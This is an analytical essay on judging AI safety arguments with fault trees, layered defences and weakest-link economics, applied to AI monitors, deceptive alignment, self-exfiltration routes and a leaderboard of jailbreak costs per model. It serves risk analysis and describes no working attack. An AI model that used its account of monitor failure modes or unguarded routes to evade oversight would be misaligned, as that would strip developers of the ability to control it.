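# Weakest links and layered defences in AI safety arguments

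## Chains, layers and mixtures of the two

Arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) safety nearly always have several parts. For example, a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, runs a second program to monitor it, limits who can use it, and assumes that the people who receive the alarms will act on them. People who think about AI risk disagree about how to judge the safety of the whole. Some hold that it is only as good as its worst part, while others hold that a few mediocre safeguards can be very good together, because all of them would have to fail at once.

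A component is any part of a safety argument that can work or fail, such as a training method, a monitor, a rule or an assumption. In a weakest-link structure, as in a chain, the whole fails if any component fails. In a defence in depth, several safeguards, called layers, protect against the same harm, which occurs only if all of them fail.

Suppose a system has three components that each fail 10% of the time, independently of the others. If all three must work, the system works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time and fails 27.1% of the time. If any one of them is enough, the system fails only when all three fail, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. The components are equally reliable in both cases, so the 271-fold difference in failure rate comes entirely from their arrangement.

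Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, including measures that would still help if alignment had failed, such as a monitor or a restriction on what the system can reach. An adversary is a person, an AI system or a search process that looks for cases in which safeguards fail, such as a criminal who rewords a forbidden request until the model answers. Layers are independent if one layer's failure makes another's no more likely, and the three 10% figures can be multiplied together only if this condition holds. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, points out that a barrier can be fully independent of its neighbour and still do little good because it fails too often when needed or acts too late.

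The chain appeals to people who think a very capable AI system leaves no room for a second try. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins with the example of landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions in testing and learn whether they anticipated everything once the craft enters the atmosphere. The book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that controlling a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would be like the hardest of these missions, but harder. On such a mission, a superb parachute doesn't make up for a faulty engine. Many people who hold this view add that a capable optimizer would seek out any remaining gap.

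Layered defences appeal to people who have examined the individual safeguards and would trust none of them alone. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) reject what they call the "unitary model", the hope for one extremely dependable technique. They argue that the risk of catastrophic harm calls for extreme reliability, but current models still fall for some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's training), and every technique depends on people who write code and on hardware that can break. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the related point that no single brilliant research idea will solve the problem, so safety will take defence in depth and a lot of infrastructure. Developers already layer their safeguards. In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) describe a stack that runs from training methods through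 filters around the deployed model to monitoring after release, with society's ability to absorb and recover from harm as the last layer. They draw the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, in which harm gets through only if the holes line up.

### Mapping an argument

Engineers use fault trees to work out which picture applies. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used them in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, according to Rausand (2005). In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) count the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale application. The commission later issued the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which NASA updated for spacecraft as the *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002).

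The analyst starts from the failure and works backward to its causes. People agree more easily on what counts as a failure than on what counts as a success. Everyone agrees that a new aircraft has failed if it crashes, but, as Stamatelatos and colleagues observe, people can dispute whether it is a success, since it may fly fast but carry too little.

A fault tree begins with a precise failure event. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that analysts define this event wrongly "a surprising number of times", which undermines the rest of the tree. They want a criterion that someone could check. If a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for twelve hours, the failure event is that at least two pumps fail to do so. For AI, "A member of the public obtains working instructions for a pathogen from this model within a year of its release" might meet this standard, but "The AI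 turns out to be unsafe" would not. Each tree covers one such event, so a complicated system needs several. Analysts drew three for the Minuteman missile, including one for accidental ignition of the motor.

The phrase "within a year" matters because a failure rate is meaningless without a unit, such as a year or an attempt. If a stack of layers misses one attempt in a thousand, the probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts gets through is 63%. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who get ten tries at a prompt injection (an input crafted to get around a model's safeguards) succeed about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 6.7% chance of success. They probably aren't independent, because attackers use what they learn from failed attempts to design the next one, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet,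 Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out.

The next step is to list the components. NASA's handbook advises analysts to "think small" by looking only for the immediate causes of each event. When no water comes from a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water reaching it. The underlying cause may be a burst main in the street, but an analyst who goes straight to the main will skip the valves in between. When an AI monitor fails to stop a harmful action, the immediate causes might be that the action never reached the monitor, that the monitor classified it as harmless, or that nobody responded to the monitor's alarm. Assumptions also belong on the list, including mundane ones about staffing.

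The analyst then joins the components with gates. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it causes the failure above, while an AND gate means that it takes all of them. To place a component, the analyst can ask whether the harm would occur if that component failed and everything else worked. If it would, every gate between the component and the harm is an OR gate, and that part of the argument is a chain. If something else would catch the problem, at least one gate above the component is an AND gate.

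Touzet and colleagues offer an illustrative fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election. Its branches are that AI generates highly convincing fakes AND human oversight fails to detect them OR micro-targeting delivers them to persuadable voters OR recommendation algorithms amplify them. The list has no brackets. By the usual convention AND binds before OR, so micro-targeting alone would be enough to destabilize the election, which can't be what they mean. A more sensible reading is that the fakes must exist, oversight must miss them, and at least one of the two delivery channels must work. If each branch independently has a 10% chance, the conventional reading gives a 19.8% chance of destabilization and the sensible one gives 0.19%, so the placement of the brackets alone changes the result about a hundredfold.

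One limitation of fault trees is that they treat every event as binary. This makes a half-open valve awkward to represent, and a somewhat honest AI model even more so. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Hal Varian worked out rules for efforts that come in degrees. Event trees are also binary. They run forward from an initiating event and branch at each safeguard according to whether it succeeds or fails. They are useful when the order of events matters more than the full list of causes.

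### Series, parallel and dependence

Engineers also call the chain a series system and the stack of layers a parallel system, after electrical circuits. Current passes through two switches in series only if both are closed, but through two in parallel if at least one is closed. Reliability block diagrams use the same convention. Each component is a block, and the system works as long as a path of working blocks runs from one end to the other.

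The probability rules for two failures, A and B, are short:

- either fails (OR): P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B given A)
- both fail (AND): P(A) × P(B given A)

The key term is P(B given A), the chance that B fails when A already has. If the three components fail independently, this is just P(B), and the chain fails 27.1% of the time and the stack 0.1%. If they always fail together, P(B given A) is 1 and both arrangements fail 10% of the time, which is an improvement for the chain but a hundred times worse for the stack.

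When failures tend to occur together, a chain becomes more reliable and a stack of layers less reliable, so multiplying probabilities as if they were independent causes opposite errors in the two cases. A pessimist who lists ten things that must all go right, and multiplies ten modest chances of success, overstates the danger if whatever makes one go right also helps the others. An optimist who multiplies the failure rates of ten layers overstates the safety if whatever defeats one tends to defeat the rest. In Dung and Mai's example of the optimist's case, ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time all fail together with a probability of one in ten billion, far better than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. If the ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, their joint failure rate is 10%, ten times that of the single technique.

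Even without knowing how component failures depend on each other, we can set limits on how often a system fails. If three components each fail 10% of the time, a chain of them fails between 10% of the time (if they always fail together) and 30% (if no two ever fail at once). A stack of them fails between 0% and 10% of the time. Adding up the failure rates in a chain therefore never underestimates its overall failure rate, and engineers routinely do this when the rates are small. For a stack, the matching upper limit is the failure rate of its best single layer. Readers should use that figure unless they find an argument about how the layers fail together that supports a lower one.

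### The smallest groups of failures

Once a tree has more than a few gates, it is hard to see whether it describes a chain or a stack of layers. The useful summary is its list of minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic failures that together cause the failure event. It is minimal if removing any member leaves a group that no longer suffices to cause the event. A chain of three components has three minimal cut sets with one member each, while a stack of three layers has one minimal cut set with three members.

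Stamatelatos and colleagues give a mixed example in which the system fails if A fails and at least one of B and C also fails. Multiplying this out, as in algebra, gives "A and B, or A and C", so the minimal cut sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. A appears in both, so it deserves more attention than B or C, and the analyst can see this before assigning any numbers.

Two kinds of cut set in the list deserve attention. The first has only one member, so that single failure can bring down the whole system. The handbook calls these failures "weak links". The second has several members, all of the same type, such as the failures of identical valves. The valves seem redundant, but a single manufacturing defect could disable them all. A stack of AI monitors built on the same underlying model would show the same pattern in the list.

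Inverting the same tree gives the minimal path sets, which are the smallest groups of components that guarantee safety if they all hold. A chain has one path set, which contains every link, while a stack of three layers has three, each containing a single layer. This version may be more useful for planning where to put effort, because the components in any one path set are together enough to prevent the harm.

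### Conjunctive and disjunctive

Philosophers and forecasters often describe these structures as conjunctive or disjunctive. A claim is conjunctive if it requires several things all to be true, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. In a chain, safety is conjunctive because every component must hold, and failure is disjunctive because any break is enough. In a stack of layers, safety is disjunctive because one working layer is enough, and failure is conjunctive because every layer must fail. The terms cause a good deal of confusion because calling an argument "conjunctive" is ambiguous unless the writer says whether they mean safety or failure.

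The debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an example. A review in Lawfare holds that the risk of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. One natural reading is that all three have to turn out badly, which makes catastrophe conjunctive and each question a layer of protection. Somebody who thinks in terms of the Mars mission would instead list things that must all turn out well, which makes catastrophe disjunctive, because any one failure is enough. If each list has three independent items, each with a 50% chance of turning out badly, the chance of catastrophe is 12.5% in the layered model and 87.5% in the chained one. Two people could agree that every item is a toss-up and still differ by that much, and evidence about any one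 of the questions would not settle which model is right.

The parts of a single system can also be layers for one kind of failure and a chain for another. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe two valves side by side in a pipe. At least one must open in each of a mission's two phases, and both must close at the end of each phase. A valve fails to open once in ten thousand times and fails to close twice in ten thousand. The valves are layers for opening, because the flow is blocked only if both fail. If the failures are independent, this happens about once in a hundred million times per phase. The valves are a chain for closing, because one valve stuck open keeps the flow going. Two valves over two phases have four chances to fail this way, which gives a probability of eight in ten thousand and accounts for nearly all of the system's failure rate.

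AI monitors behave like the valves. Suppose three monitors watch an AI agent, and any one of them can halt a task. They form a stack against harm, because a dangerous action gets through only if all three miss it. But a harmless task goes ahead only if none of them raises a false alarm, which makes the same monitors a chain against interruption. If each one independently flags 10% of harmless tasks, together they halt 27.1% of those tasks.

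### Layers made of chains

Real systems mix chains and layers at two levels. The lower level is inside a single layer. A monitor works only if it sees the action, recognizes it as dangerous, and gets a response in time. If each of these three links fails 10% of the time, the monitor misses 27.1% of dangerous actions. Three such monitors in a stack miss about 2.0%, roughly twenty times the 0.1% expected if each monitor as a whole failed 10% of the time. Anyone who quotes a failure rate for a layer should be able to say which of the layer's assumptions the figure includes.

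Layers provide even less protection when they share a link. Suppose all three monitors send their alarms to the same person on call, who fails to respond 10% of the time. Each monitor still misses 27.1% of dangerous actions when tested alone, so individual tests don't reveal the change. But the joint miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous cases that every layer misses, rises from 2.0% to about 10.6%. With separate links, there were 27 minimal cut sets of three failures each. Sharing the responder leaves eight of these and adds one that consists only of the responder's failure, which accounts for 10 of the 10.6 percentage points.

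### A stack for every route

The upper level of mixing concerns routes to harm, each of which needs its own layers. Defences form a stack only if they block the same route. A filter that blocks requests for weapon designs does not stop a model from copying itself out of a data centre, so it is a mistake to multiply the filter's failure rate by that of a safeguard against self-copying.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), has this structure. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks.) The plan separates four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It proposes to counter misuse by keeping dangerous capabilities away from hostile people through security, access restrictions, monitoring and changes to the model. It has two lines of defence against misalignment: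 training and oversight that help to build an aligned model, and system-level measures that limit the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The technical work focuses on misuse and misalignment. An estimate of overall safety would also have to include mistakes and structural risks, however good the defences against the other two became.

Touzet and colleagues show the same thing with a bow-tie diagram, which puts a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In their diagram, the event is humans losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes are emergent capabilities, rapid self-improvement and deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals. The preventive barriers are red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), limits on computing power and interpretability tools, which examine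 a model's inner workings. The figure of 0.1% applies only if all three barriers stand in the way of the same cause. But limits on computing power bear mostly on self-improvement, and it's hard to see what they would do about a deceptive model already in use. A reader therefore has to count the barriers separately for each cause, and may well find only one.

With independent routes and independent layers, and with someone or something trying every route, the arithmetic fits on one line:

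P(safe) = the product, over all routes, of (1 − the product of that route's layer failure rates)

The inner product describes the stack of layers on each route, and the outer product describes the chain of routes. A pure stack and a pure chain are both special cases. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing, one route with three layers has a 99.9% chance of holding, and three routes with one layer each have a 72.9% chance of all holding.

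Suppose someone tries two routes, and every layer misses 10% of attempts. Route A has three layers and route B has one, so A lets 0.1% of attempts through and B lets 10% through. P(safe) is therefore 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.8991, and the system fails 10.09% of the time. Suppose also that there is money for one more layer.

| Arrangement | Gets through on A | Gets through on B | Whole fails |
|---|---|---|---|
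| Three layers on A, one on B | 0.1% | 10% | 10.09% |
| A fourth layer on A | 0.01% | 10% | 10.01% |
| A second layer on B | 0.1% | 1% | 1.10% |

The fourth layer on A cuts the leakage on that route tenfold but barely changes the total failure rate. Even a perfect layer on A would leave the total at 10%. The same fourth layer on B cuts the total by a factor of about nine.

This table supports both views. The failure probabilities of imperfect layers multiply along each route, as advocates of defence in depth expect, but the worst-defended route determines the overall result, as advocates of the weakest-link view expect. Engineers already apply this in practice. One ground rule in NASA's handbook is to stop developing an AND gate with four or more inputs if smaller groups of failures exist elsewhere in the tree. In the example, B's single layer is a cut set of one, so analysts should not be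 studying A's fourth layer while that cut set remains.

The formula applies only under certain conditions. If each attempt is equally likely to take either route, the starting arrangement fails 5.05% of the time. An adversary who knows about B and always takes it succeeds 10% of the time. Routes may also share a layer. DeepMind's plan, for example, uses monitoring against both misuse and misalignment. Sharing a layer makes it more likely that both routes fail at once, but it hardly changes the chance that at least one fails, because dependence between the links of a chain doesn't weaken it.

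The hardest condition to meet is that the list of routes be complete. If someone is sure to try a route with no layers, that route contributes a factor of zero, and P(safe) is zero however many layers protect the others. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that a fault tree contains only the faults its analyst judged realistic, which is a serious restriction for AI. Jackson and colleagues note that the classical methods assume analysts can identify and specify most failure modes in advance, which suits a reactor much better than a general-purpose system in open-ended environments.

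As a rule of thumb, NASA's handbook treats calculated probabilities of around one in a billion or lower as "fictitious", and generally a sign that the fault tree leaves out likelier ways to fail. The one in ten billion calculated for ten independent layers is below that threshold. If there is also one overlooked route with no safeguard, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody tries it, the failure rate is 0.1%, and the route with ten layers accounts for about a ten-millionth of that.

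## Choosing the rule by which parts add up

Fault trees leave out the people who decide how much effort to put into each component. Jack Hirshleifer studied such decisions in a 1983 paper on public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who didn't help pay for them. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer added the weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest contribution counts, and the best-shot rule, under which only the largest does.

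Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt retell Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, an island called Anarchia, in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (2013). Each citizen decides how strong a dike to build on their own land, and the sea floods the whole island if the weakest dike breaks. A citizen who builds higher than the lowest neighbour gains nothing from the extra height. The best-shot rule fits cases where one success is enough for everybody. In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang give the example of a censorship-resistant network, where a document stays available as long as one machine holding it survives.

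Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the rules to computer systems, whose reliability depends on the effort of many programmers and administrators, and illustrates them with a walled city. Under total effort, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' work. Under weakest link, the wall varies in height and attackers come over the lowest point. Under best shot, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

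### Who sets the reliability

In Varian's model, each agent chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit. A rule F turns everyone's efforts into one number by taking their sum, minimum or maximum, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. An agent who values a working system at v can expect

P(F) × v − c × x

P rises with F, but by less and less. Varian looks for Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where nobody could do better by changing only their own effort.

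Suppose a merchant and a farmer defend the city. Its survival is worth v = 10 to the merchant and v = 4 to the farmer, and a unit of effort costs either of them c = 1. Let the city's chance of survival be P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), so that each unit of effort removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. Someone building alone would stop when v × e^(−F) = c, or F = ln(v/c). The merchant would stop at 2.30, where the city has a 90% chance of surviving, and the farmer at 1.39, where it has a 75% chance.

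Under total effort, the merchant builds all 2.30 units, for a reliability of 0.90, and the farmer free rides because the wall is already stronger than the farmer would build alone. In general, the agent with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work and sets the reliability. A planner who counted the value to both people would keep building until 14 × e^(−F) = 1, at 2.64 units and a reliability of 0.93. The agent who does the work also may not be the one with the lowest cost. If the farmer could build at half the merchant's cost, the farmer's ratio would be 8, still below the merchant's 10, so the merchant would still do all the building.

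Under the weakest-link rule, the farmer won't build above 1.39 units, and the merchant has no reason to build higher than the farmer. The agent with the lowest ratio of value to cost, here the farmer, therefore sets the reliability, which is 0.75. The planner also does worse than before, because both people have to build every unit of height. The planner stops when 14 × e^(−F) = 2, at 1.95 units each and a reliability of 0.86.

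The figure of 0.75 comes from the best of many equilibria. Any equal height from zero to 1.39 is stable. Even zero is, because a merchant whose neighbour builds nothing would waste effort on a wall with a gap in it. Varian assumes the two will reach the best equilibrium because both prefer it.

In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), Hirshleifer corrected a diagram of this case from the original paper. In the corrected version, each person matches the other's contribution up to a personal maximum and contributes no more beyond it. The equilibrium is unchanged, but the new curves show more clearly that the two people would argue about heights between the farmer's maximum of 1.39 and the merchant's of 2.30. In that range, which includes the efficient height, one can gain only at the other's expense. In the example, going from 1.39 to 1.95 raises the merchant's payoff from 6.11 to 6.63 and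 lowers the farmer's from 1.61 to 1.48. The farmer won't do this voluntarily, although the merchant could compensate the farmer for the loss and keep most of the gain.

Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the merchant building alone, but this example has a second equilibrium in which the farmer builds alone. If the farmer has already built a wall of 1.39, the merchant can't add to it and would have to build a separate, taller one. The merchant would get 6.70 by building and 7.50 by sheltering behind the farmer's wall, so the person who cares most about the city may end up relying on the worse wall.

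| Rule | Reliability in equilibrium | Reliability at the social optimum | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 0.90 | 0.93 | The merchant |
| Weakest link | Anything from 0 to 0.75 | 0.86 | The farmer, at best |
| Best shot | 0.90 or 0.75 | 0.93 | Whoever builds |

The order in which people act matters too. If the merchant moves first under total effort, the merchant can build nothing and leave the farmer to build 1.39, which lowers reliability to 0.75. Building alone would be better for the merchant only if the merchant valued the city at roughly 15 or more. Varian therefore recommends that the agent with the lower ratio of value to cost go first. Gächter and co-authors tested the theory in a laboratory and found that people provide less when they move in turn. But some second movers punished a stingy first mover by contributing nothing themselves, so going first was less of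 an advantage than Varian predicted. Under weakest link, taking turns should help, because a first mover who knows that the other will match them has no reason to settle for one of the worse equilibria.

### More agents, and how people behave in experiments

If agents differ, adding more of them tends to raise reliability under total effort and lower it under weakest link, because reliability depends on the lowest cost among the agents under the first rule and the highest under the second. Suppose every agent values reliability at 10 and has a cost drawn at random between 1 and 5. One agent alone achieves 0.70 on average. Three agents average 0.80 under total effort and at best 0.60 under weakest link, and seven average 0.85 and at best 0.55. Varian finds that if the agents are identical, their number doesn't affect the equilibrium under either rule, although under total effort the socially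 optimal amount of effort grows with every person who benefits.

Hirshleifer expected free riding to be mildest under weakest link, where nobody can rely on others to contribute in their place, and worst under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules in two formats. When subjects moved in turn, their behaviour strongly confirmed the theory under every rule. When they submitted sealed bids at the same time, which is harder because they had to guess what others would contribute, their behaviour partly matched the theory.

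Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, describe a later best-shot experiment by Prasnikar and Roth, and note that Harrison and Hirshleifer had obtained similar results. One player names a quantity, and the other sees it and names another. Both players benefit from the larger quantity, but each pays $0.82 for every unit they named themselves. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, and each additional unit is worth five cents less than the one before. If the first player names zero, a selfish second player will buy four units, since the fifth is worth only $0.80. The first player should therefore name zero and collect $3.70, which leaves the second player with $0.42.

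Subjects played ten times, always in the same role and against a new opponent. In one version they knew that both players had the same payoffs. In the other they knew only their own, as in Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiment. By the tenth round, the lopsided outcome was the most common in both versions. Among the subjects who knew both players' payoffs, every first player had learned to name zero before that round.

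Four units is far fewer than would be best for the pair. Since both players benefit from every unit, they would do best jointly by buying twelve, for a combined profit of $7.56 instead of $4.12. If the same payoffs applied under a weakest-link rule, both players would have to buy each unit, so the pair would do best with four units each. Two selfish players would also be willing to buy four each, as long as the other did the same. Weakest link therefore produces little free riding, because people are willing to do what is worth doing, but it also reduces how much is worth doing.

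According to Cartwright and colleagues, weakest-link experiments confirmed Hirshleifer's prediction with two players and mostly confirmed it with three, but with more than three players contributions typically fall quickly to the minimum. In the standard version of the game, each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and receives 0.6 + 0.2 × (the lowest number anyone picked) − 0.1 × (their own number). Everyone gets 1.3 if all pick 7 and 0.7 if all pick 1, but a player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 gets 0.1.

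Simple arithmetic explains much of the collapse. Suppose a player thinks each of the others will pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 is worthwhile only if the chance that all of them pick 7 is at least 50%. That takes 50% confidence in the other player in a group of two, 79% confidence in each of the others in a group of four, and 93% in a group of ten. Varian's assumption that people find the best equilibrium is reasonable for two agents but looks optimistic for ten.

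Cartwright and colleagues tried to fix this by having one player in each group of four choose first, in public. Some groups did much better because the leader picked a high number and the others followed. Most groups still did badly, and the experimenters mainly blame the leaders. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, another laboratory study, compares total effort with weakest link when a group must reach an unknown threshold. AI safety shares this complication, because nobody knows how much effort is enough. The uncertainty made no difference to contributions under total effort, but it was particularly harmful under weakest link, where nobody can make up for one person's low contribution. Non-binding pledges improved the odds of success under both rules, and more so under weakest link.

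### Fines and standards of care

Under total effort, a fine can correct the shortfall. If the merchant has to pay 4, the farmer's loss, whenever the city falls, the merchant has 14 at stake and builds the optimal 2.64. Varian recommends placing the fine on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply. (The payoff in Varian's paper adds the fine instead of subtracting it, but the condition derived from it is right.)

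Suppose now that the merchant pays the farmer the 4 as compensation, which lawyers call strict liability. The farmer then receives 4 whether the city stands or falls, and so builds nothing. This does no harm under total effort, because the farmer wasn't going to build anyway. Under weakest link, however, the city's reliability drops to zero because the farmer's stretch of the wall is at zero.

Varian solves the weakest-link problem with a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of due care at the socially optimal level, which is 1.95 in the example. If the city falls, anyone who met the standard owes nothing, and anyone who built below it pays the other person's loss. Suppose the merchant meets the standard. The farmer's expected payoff is 1.48 from meeting it too. Going back to 1.39 would save the farmer a little effort but add a one-in-four chance of owing 10, which lowers the expected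 payoff to −0.89. So the farmer builds to the standard, and nobody builds higher because the extra height would be useless.

In this example, the rule also removes the bad equilibria. If the farmer builds nothing, the city is sure to fall, and a merchant below the standard would owe 4, while meeting the standard costs only 1.95. If the merchant builds nothing, the farmer has even more reason to meet the standard, because a farmer below it would owe 10. Meeting the standard is also the better choice when the other builds to any height in between. Varian, who expected other equilibria to survive, also valued the standard as a focal point, because it lets everyone know what height to expect of the others. The experiments suggest that groups of more than three badly need such a focal point.

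### When somebody attacks

So far the city has faced a hazard that doesn't respond to the wall, but Varian's last model adds an attacker. The defender exerts effort x and the attacker y, and reliability depends on the difference between them. The defender pays c per unit of effort and values success at v, while the attacker pays d per unit and gains w if the system fails. Varian concludes that if c/v is smaller than d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender exerts just enough effort to deter further attacks. If c/v is larger, the defender has to exert as much effort as it can and the attacker keeps attacking.

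This conclusion needs a limit on the attacker's effort, which Varian doesn't state. Suppose the defender has the merchant's numbers, a cost of 1 and a value of 10, while the attacker has a cost of 1 per unit and gains 4 from failure. By Varian's test, the attacker makes no effort and the defender chooses 2.30 units. But the test only checks whether a slightly larger attack would be profitable. Since returns to defence diminish, each unit of attack does more damage than the one before. An attacker who does nothing has a 10% chance of gaining 4, which is worth 0.4. An attack of 2.30 units cancels the defence completely and gains 4 for certain, for a profit of 1.70. The outcome without an attack is therefore stable only if the attacker can't exert more than about 1.6 units. The problem is worse in Varian's second case, because with this kind of P the formula assigns the attacker the least profitable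 effort available.

When a large surprise attack can be worthwhile, neither side wants to be predictable, so *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) lets both sides randomize. The attacker and the defender simultaneously allocate force to a number of targets, and whoever sends more force to a target wins it, with ties going to the defender. The targets belong to two kinds of network. The attacker takes a weakest-link network by winning any one of its targets, but has to win every target to take a best-shot network. The attacker wins the whole contest by taking a single network, so the defender has to hold them all.

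The outcome depends on a single measure of the defender's strength:

α = (value to the defender) / (value to the attacker × exposure)

Exposure is the sum of 1 for each target in a weakest-link network and 1/n for each best-shot network of n targets. A defender with one three-target network of each kind has an exposure of 3 + 1/3. If success is worth 10 to the defender and 1 to the attacker, α is 3. The attacker then makes no attack two-thirds of the time, attacks the weakest-link network 30% of the time, and attacks the best-shot network about 3% of the time. If success is also worth 10 to the attacker, α falls to 0.3. The attacker then always attacks, choosing the weakest-link network 90% of the time. The defender can no longer expect a net gain and leaves everything undefended 70% of the time.

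In every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one network, and if that network is a weakest-link network, they strike only one target in it. The attacker chooses where to strike at random, so the defender can't ignore any possible target. Kovenock and Roberson contrast this with earlier models in which the attacker hits every target at once. In those models, sending more force to a target improves the odds of winning it but doesn't guarantee a win. The prediction of a single, targeted attack may therefore depend on the assumption that the larger force always wins.

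### Best shot is not defence in depth

The best-shot rule and defence in depth have different implications for weak layers, but they are easy to confuse because one good layer is enough in both.

Suppose a city has three walls, 3, 5 and 9 metres high, and attackers whose ladders are equally likely to be any length up to 10 metres. Alone, the walls would let in 70%, 50% and 10% of attackers. All three together also let in 10%, because any ladder that reaches over the highest wall reaches over the other two, so the lower walls add no protection. If the city instead had three groups of guards who miss 70%, 50% and 10% of intruders for unrelated reasons, together they would miss 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 3.5%. The two weaker groups would therefore cut the number of successful intruders by almost two-thirds compared with the best group alone.

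The walls follow the best-shot rule because their strengths are fixed and they all face the same force. The guards fail independently, so their failure rates multiply and each group helps. Real layers can be anywhere between these two cases, and the only way to find out where is to measure them.

The weakest-link rule has the same limitation. It takes the minimum of the success rates, whereas the chain of independent components in the previous section multiplies them. The table shows two components that work 90% and 75% of the time, and the effect of improving one of them.

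| Arrangement | Starting reliability | Weaker part raised to 85% | Stronger part raised to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, same force on both (minimum) | 75% | 85% | 75% |
| Chain, independent failures | 67.5% | 76.5% | 71.3% |
| Stack, same force on both (maximum) | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Stack, independent failures | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% |

Work on the stronger part of a chain is useless only in the first row. So someone who says that effort spent anywhere but on the weakest link is wasted is assuming that every link must hold, and also that either a single force tests all the links at once or an attacker can see the weakest one and targets it.

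Independent layers follow Varian's total-effort rule if effort reduces each layer's failures in the way the merchant and farmer example assumes. If one layer with effort x misses a fraction e^(−x) of attacks, and another with effort z independently misses e^(−z), together they miss e^(−(x + z)), which depends only on the sum of the two efforts. Teams running separate layers may therefore be tempted to free ride on each other.

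In the best-shot networks of Kovenock and Roberson's game, adding targets helps the defender because of secrecy, rather than independence as with the guards. The attacker has to commit force to each target without knowing which one the defender has reinforced. An extra target therefore increases the force needed to attack the network, even though the defender never reinforces more than one at a time.

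### The least careful developer

Several companies develop very capable AI models, and each decides how much to spend on safeguards. To find out which rule applies to them, a reader can imagine that the least careful company stops trying altogether. If the others could make up for this by working harder, the companies' efforts add up. If not, the least careful company determines the risk for everyone.

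Misuse by the public comes close to the second case. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that breaking them would cost more than $14,000. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to get harmful information in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone.

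For an attacker with no preference among the four models, misuse therefore costs at most $58. Making the two strongest models ten times harder to break would not change that cost. If Grok were as hard to break as Gemini, the cost would still be under $300, and it would reach $14,000 only if Grok and Gemini both matched the two strongest models. FAR.AI also concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on the weakest safeguards on any accessible frontier model.

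These prices are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. FAR.AI says that a skilled attacker could probably find far more ways in, and that finding no universal jailbreak in these tests does not certify a model as secure. The gap between the models is better evidence than any single price.

The weakest-link rule also applies only if any model would serve the attacker equally well, which often isn't true. If only the most advanced model can help with some dangerous task, its safeguards determine the risk for that task, and a careless developer matters only after catching up in capability. Careful developers can also reduce the risk when attackers try their models first. As FAR.AI points out, an attacker who keeps getting refused may give up, or may make enough attempts for security staff to notice. This is less likely to help against an attacker who has seen a leaderboard of model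 safeguards, who will presumably try the weakest model first.

Hirshleifer's 1985 correction mentions a family of rules that suits this mixture. Each contribution gets a weight based on its rank from smallest to largest, and the weighted contributions are added up. Equal weights give total effort, while putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives weakest link. Suppose four developers' safeguards stop 99%, 99%, 70% and 50% of attempts, and that half of attackers try models until they reach the weakest, while the other half use whichever one they happen to have. Overall, the safeguards stop about 65% of attempts. Improving the weakest model's safeguards by one percentage point raises that overall figure five times as much as improving any other model's by the same amount.

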